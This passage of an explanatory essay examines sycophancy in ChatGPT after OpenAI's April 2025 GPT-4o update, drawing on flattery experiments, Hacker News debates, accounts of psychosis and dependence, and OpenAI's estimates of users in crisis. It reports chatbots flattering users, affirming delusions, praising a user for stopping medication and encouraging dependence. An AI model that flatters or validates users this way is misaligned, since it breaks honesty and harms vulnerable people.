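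By March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI could not safely assume that more use meant a better product. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a study that OpenAI's safety researchers published that month with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use did the harm, because unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more. The safety researchers' idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions made no progress for months. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

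### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

The most direct evidence for the incentive comes from experiments with people who had no stake in OpenAI. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

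They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong, and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how participants who got sycophantic responses differed from those who didn't.

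| Experiment | Participants | Rated themselves more "in the right" by | Less willing to repair the relationship by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat of eight turns about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

A friendlier tone did not significantly change these two outcomes, and neither did believing that a human had written the reply. This suggests that a company could remove the emojis and exclamation marks from a chatbot like ChatGPT without weakening the effect of its flattery.

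Participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, were more willing to use it again and thought its answers were better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, covers the first and third of these experiments and reports that participants in both rated the sycophantic AI's responses 9% higher in quality. The researchers concluded that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

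That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the researchers asked people whether they would return but didn't track whether they did. Participants also answered after only one reply or one short conversation, and SeanAnderson had liked the April update at first too. The experiments don't show whether flattery keeps people for months, but they do show why a brief user test is likely to favour a flattering model. OpenAI relied on a user test when it launched the update.

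#### The March 2026 threads

In March 2026, oldfrenchfries started a Hacker News thread about the research. rsynnott pointed to the finding that people would return to the sycophantic AI, and wrote that vendors have "a perverse incentive here" and would lose money by fixing the problem, even if they could. griffzhowl compared the companies to human flatterers, who act to gain favour and not for the good of the person they advise. rossdavidh, like the earlier critics of ratings, thought that learning from users' approval was enough to produce flattery, even without such a motive.

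When kibwen said that markets optimize for profit, not good sense, SlinkyOnStairs objected that AI is "ludicrously unprofitable for nearly all involved". This is imgabe's argument on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, because a company losing money may be even more anxious to show growth.

Some commenters criticized the research itself. trimbo thought anonymous Reddit users were a poor comparison, because friends and subordinates often avoid telling people they are wrong. This is a fair criticism of the 49% figure, but it doesn't affect the experiments on whether people trusted the AI and would return to it, which compared one AI with another. maddmann pointed out that the live-chat results could equally mean that some AI models improve how people handle conflict. This is also a good point, because participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, and the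 difference could come from the sycophantic model doing harm, the other model helping, or both.

In a second thread that month, *Folk are getting dangerously attached to AI*, kgeist complained that the researchers had tested outdated models such as GPT-4o, when OpenAI had trained its successor, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. The 11 models did include GPT-5. kgeist also proposed comparing successive versions, which would show whether companies were reducing the flattery or just promising to. In the same thread, jmyeet argued that a company that optimizes for engagement, continued queries and subscriptions will end up with "yes men".

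### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Something like a test of that incentive came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users told OpenAI that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

This shows that some people wanted GPT-4o's manner enough to protest when they lost it, as Goedecke had guessed in April. The version they missed was milder than the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier, so their protests aren't evidence that they wanted that update. Some may also have disliked losing a familiar product without warning, and people who protest online aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT's users.

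In October 2025, according to extracts on Slashdot, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI managed ChatGPT by how many people used it, but it dates from six months after the April update and doesn't establish what the company was aiming for in April.

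OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, even though some users were still attached to it. This counts against the more cynical view that the company would keep any flattering model for as long as people wanted it. The decision was probably easier by then, because users who missed GPT-4o's warmth could choose a "friendly" personality for the newer models.

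## Do flattering chatbots harm users' mental health?

In the main thread, the commenter thethethethe described an acquaintance in "a rapidly escalating psychotic break" who was spending a lot of time talking to ChatGPT. The commenter had read some of the chats, called them grim, and said ChatGPT was reinforcing the person's delusions and was still doing so after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

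siffin replied that anyone who turns to a chatbot to confirm ideas from a mental health episode must be very ill already and "will find validation anywhere". Someone with schizophrenia, siffin wrote, may take a passer-by for a demon with a coded message, or see a sign in the halo around a street lamp. thethethethe thought a chatbot was worse because it agrees with everything, never gets tired and is always available. Psychosis also develops by degrees, so a person who gets help early may never reach the stage that siffin described.

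siffin is clearly right that people can have delusions without a chatbot. But a street lamp can't answer questions. Someone who sees a message in one has to work out the rest alone, whereas a chatbot can supply arguments, details and suggestions for what to do next. It doesn't follow that chatbots make psychosis more common or more severe, and neither commenter had evidence on that beyond people they had known.

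### The conversation about stopping medication

thethethethe also linked to a Reddit screenshot as an example of the danger. voidspark called the example "bullshit" and posted a link to the full conversation, in which the user had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and reported hearing what seemed to be the voice of God.

The two commenters quoted different parts of the conversation. Near the start, ChatGPT called the experience "a really powerful and important moment" and said such experiences "can be real and sacred". It responded to the news about the medication by advising the user to stay grounded. Later it told the user to call 911 and not to act on a plan that could harm them and others, and wrote, "You are in a state of psychosis". The commenter voidspark thought this showed that the model had quickly recognised the danger even with its sycophantic system prompt.

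thethethethe replied that it had taken "some serious leading prompts" to get there. Right after the first answer, the user had asked why ChatGPT hadn't told them to see their doctor, and what had changed in its programming. Nobody in a psychotic break would ask that, thethethethe argued. This is a good objection, but it also weakens thethethethe's own example. A user who asks about the model's programming was probably testing it, so the conversation is better evidence of how GPT-4o could respond than of what it did to a patient. The first answer was still a serious failure, because a real patient might have stopped reading there.

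Stokel-Walker described a similar example from the same days in *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*. A user reportedly said they had stopped their medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them on "taking control of your own life". In the main thread, jslpc, who takes medication for epileptic seizures, wrote that ChatGPT praised stopping it abruptly as courageous if the prompt sounded confident. But bowsamic posted a ChatGPT reply from after the rollback warning that stopping medication could be risky without medical supervision. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference.

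Commenters also disagreed about what a good answer would be. avereveard wanted the model to say it wasn't qualified and refuse to go further. make3 objected that people don't want a model that refuses to interact, and thought it could disagree while showing that it understood. getnormality suggested asking which medication it was and whether the person knew what usually happens when people stop taking it. Asking these questions seems better than a flat refusal, which might send the person to a more agreeable chatbot.

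### Accounts of mania and dependence

Several people in the main thread told stories like thethethethe's, none of which can be verified. TZubiri knew of at least three people "in a manic relationship with gpt". ciguy had watched someone spiral into what looked like a manic episode over several weeks of Facebook posts. ChatGPT had told this person that they had five or six rare cognitive traits, and that the chance of anyone having them all was one in a trillion. At first ciguy suspected the person was trying to become an AI influencer, but came to think they really believed it.

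labrador's account was first-hand. He described himself as a retired man with bipolar disorder and a substance use disorder, living alone and happy in his solitude. GPT-4o told him he was a genius whose words the world would one day celebrate. He asked it to stop, but it wouldn't, and he ended up spending 12 hours a day with a persona he called The Muse. He thought that ChatGPT's new memory features might have contributed, or that he had changed his prompts to get more praise.

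GPT-4o also gave labrador an explanation of why it was so addictive: he was retired, lived alone and got little praise for his ideas, so praise would "maximize his engagement". This is poor evidence of what OpenAI intended, because GPT-4o could have made it up from what he had told it.

Another commenter, iagooar, thought that anyone distressed by a chatbot's constant agreement should spend less time at the computer and go for a walk. But labrador had enjoyed it, calling it "fun while it lasted", and ciguy's acquaintance seemed pleased to be called one in a trillion. If flattery does harm users who enjoy it, they may be the least likely to complain.

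OpenAI had also recognised a milder form of dependence. In a report that PolitiFact quotes, the company found that some users of a more human-like version of the chatbot appeared to form emotional connections with it, and warned that this might reduce "their need for human interaction".

### Would they have become ill anyway?

The argument between siffin and thethethethe resumed within days. In May 2025 Hacker News discussed a Rolling Stone article about people who had lost partners and relatives to spiritual fantasies involving ChatGPT. One commenter thought most of the believers would have joined a cult if they had lived before the internet. Another replied, "You have no way to know that", and added that downloading a popular app is far easier than finding a cult. Someone else linked to OpenAI's first post as an admission that GPT-4o had been sycophantic.

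In June, a New York Times report, "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling", prompted the discussion. A later copy of its thread shows 58 points. One person in the report, a New York accountant, had come to believe he was living in a simulation. He asked ChatGPT whether he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it completely, and it told him he would not fall. According to the newsletter digest *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, his delusion lifted after he asked some follow-up questions.

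infecto, who had skimmed the report, concluded that everyone in it had severe mental health problems, and that those who denied it "must have been undiagnosed". No case could count against this claim, because any new one would simply reveal another undiagnosed illness. Noumenon72 suspected that the accountant had argued with ChatGPT for pages to get that answer, and wanted to see the raw logs. This is a reasonable thing to want, though snowwrestler replied that the reporters had reviewed the entire logs in some of the cases.

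myrmidon changed their mind. The sycophancy episode had seemed to them like "a silly little mis-optimization and quite hilarious", but the report persuaded them that such behaviour could easily do harm. They still found the article a bit overdramatic.

#### "AI psychosis"

By August people were using the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone develops delusions, or gets worse, while talking to a chatbot. The term is not a medical diagnosis, and it is ambiguous on the point commenters were arguing about, because it can mean a psychosis that AI caused or one that is merely about AI.

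That month, Hacker News users discussed a series of posts by Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in training, in a thread with 121 points. Sakata began by saying he had seen 12 people hospitalized "after losing touch with reality because of AI". He later wrote that as far as anyone knows, AI doesn't cause psychosis but "UNMASKS" it. Most of the people he had seen were also under other strains, such as sleep loss, drugs or mood episodes. He added that delusions follow the culture, so people who might once have thought the CIA was watching them now think ChatGPT has chosen them.

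leephillips accused Sakata of contradicting himself, and modeless thought he was farming for engagement. degamad offered a better reading, in which AI did not cause the underlying illness but made it bad enough to put the person in hospital. If so, siffin and thethethethe could both have been right. A person can be prone to psychosis and still avoid an episode, or have a milder one, if nothing sets it off.

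Commenters' own stories fit this middle position fairly well. gwbas1c knew someone who was hospitalized in about 2002 after a similar spiral with much more primitive chatbots, and who later had another. In January 2026 a commenter described a friend whose problems began before ChatGPT but who came to build his days around it. When he didn't like an answer, he deleted the conversation and started again with a stronger hint, until ChatGPT told him what he wanted to hear. Although his illness came first, a television probably couldn't have given him the answers he wanted in this way.

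The April update can't have started the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already getting strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in the same month a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about ChatGPT after her son had a "delusional breakdown". The update could have made such cases worse, but it was live for only a few days, and many of the stories describe weeks of conversation.

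*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a forum post, nevertheless describes the talk of ChatGPT psychosis as an extension of the earlier argument about sycophancy, and blames RLHF. This is a plausible explanation of the chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't explain why so many people who received the same flattery found it funny or annoying.

### A small risk or a duty of care?

Some commenters accepted that chatbots harm a few people but thought the harm was small. In April, voidspark called such cases an inevitable "edge case out of hundreds of millions of users". In a November 2025 thread on the New York Times investigation of OpenAI, another commenter listed the annual deaths from smoking (8 million), obesity (4 million), alcohol (2.6 million), cars (1.2 million) and coconuts (150, a less plausible figure). This commenter argued that AI might prevent far more deaths than it causes, so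 the tragedies were no reason to ban it.

That is a fair argument against a ban. It is weaker against making a chatbot less flattering, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for society than giving up cars. One reply used the same list to argue that even a useful product needs constant safety improvements and honest makers, because cigarette companies had lied about the risks and car companies had resisted seat belts. The comparison also needs a figure for chatbots, and nobody has a good one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The count includes only the cases that reporters could find.

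The November thread also included a long argument about chatbot partners. One commenter worried that a partner that has no life of its own and never challenges anyone leaves people unprepared for real relationships. Another replied that for many of these users the alternative was no interaction at all. Someone compared this to the argument for safe injection sites for heroin users, and another commenter accepted the comparison and saw nothing wrong with it.

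Others thought companies had a duty to protect vulnerable users whatever had made them vulnerable. In the June thread, sReinwald pointed out that food makers put nut warnings on labels even though food doesn't create nut allergies. jaredwiener's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in* (2025), a much larger thread with 444 points, was about a New York Times report that August. Kapura, who found the messages between the boy and ChatGPT devastating, wrote that OpenAI "must be compelled to protect the users".

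This position is easier to defend than the claim that chatbots cause mental illness, because it doesn't depend on that claim, but it is hard to put into practice. duskwuff explained that software can detect a request about chemical weapons fairly reliably, but that delusional talk overlaps with religion, philosophy, role-play and fictional worldbuilding. A filter strict enough to catch every delusion would also interrupt many novelists. Reducing flattery for everyone avoids this problem because it doesn't require identifying who is ill.

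Both sides also questioned each other's motives. Jackpillar claimed that about 90% of the people in these threads were heavily invested in the AI boom and so had to "hand wave anything negative". Nobody could check this, because the threads don't show who works in AI or owns shares in it. sReinwald, one of the strongest advocates of regulation, replied that they ran their employer's AI infrastructure and spent an embarrassing amount on AI. resource_waste accused licensed therapists of attacking a competitor. In another thread, TiredOfLife noted that the New York Times was suing OpenAI.

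### How many users are in crisis?

The January 2026 thread was about a lawsuit. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) had reported that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman were suing both companies over a murder-suicide by her son, a former tech worker. According to randycupertino's *OpenAI Accused of Withholding ChatGPT Logs in Murder-Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI was now accused of withholding his chats from the days before the deaths.

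One commenter wrote that of ChatGPT's 700 million users, a million a week showed signs of mental distress. Another pointed out that about one person in seven has a mental health problem, which is 100 times that rate. This commenter suggested the obvious explanation, that showing distress in a chat is different from being ill.

The figure of a million was also a loose version of OpenAI's published estimate. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, the company estimated how many of them showed certain signs in their conversations in a given week.

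| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide. At that rate, 800 million users would include more than 2.5 million people with schizophrenia even if ChatGPT harmed none of them, though many would show no sign of it in a given week's chats. The figures don't rule out harm either, because the 560,000 could easily include thousands of people whom ChatGPT made ill.

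The blogger Scott Alexander tried to count the cases connected with AI more directly. For *In Search of AI Psychosis* (2025), he asked his readers whether anyone close to them had developed AI psychosis, and more than 4,000 answered. He estimated that it affects 1 in 100,000 people a year on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one, or between 8,000 and 80,000 cases a year among 800 million people. The estimate is rough because his readers are an unusual group and were judging other people's minds. Even the higher figure is far below OpenAI's, which makes sense because OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause.

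### What would show that chatbots cause harm?

In a thread that summer about people committed to psychiatric hospitals, modeless argued that if ChatGPT were responsible, the overall rate of commitments should go up. smallerize replied that nobody tracks commitments in real time, and that drug use, homelessness and hospital budgets also affect them. tempestn asked whether ChatGPT users have such episodes more often than non-users. In an August thread, ACCount37 thought the answer could be anything from a tenfold increase to "basically the same headcount" with a new theme.

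Comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether flattering chatbots harm mental health, because illness could also cause heavy use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night. Researchers would have to follow people with similar psychiatric histories over time and record whether heavy use came before the first symptoms.

Tests of the models show what an ill person might encounter, but they don't measure what happens to that person afterwards. sReinwald cited a test from the June report in which GPT-4o affirmed psychotic claims 68% of the time, and OldfieldFund took ten minutes of ordinary conversation to get Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to agree that he or she was God.

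OpenAI was better placed than anyone to find out whether flattering chatbots harm users' mental health. If it assigned users at random in its A/B test of the April update, it could have compared signs of crisis in the two groups. These signs are rare, so the test would have needed to be big. Suppose 0.07% of users on the old model showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the new model doubled the rate. With 1,000 people in each group, OpenAI would expect 0.7 cases in one and 1.4 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 200,000 in each, it would expect 140 and 280, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.
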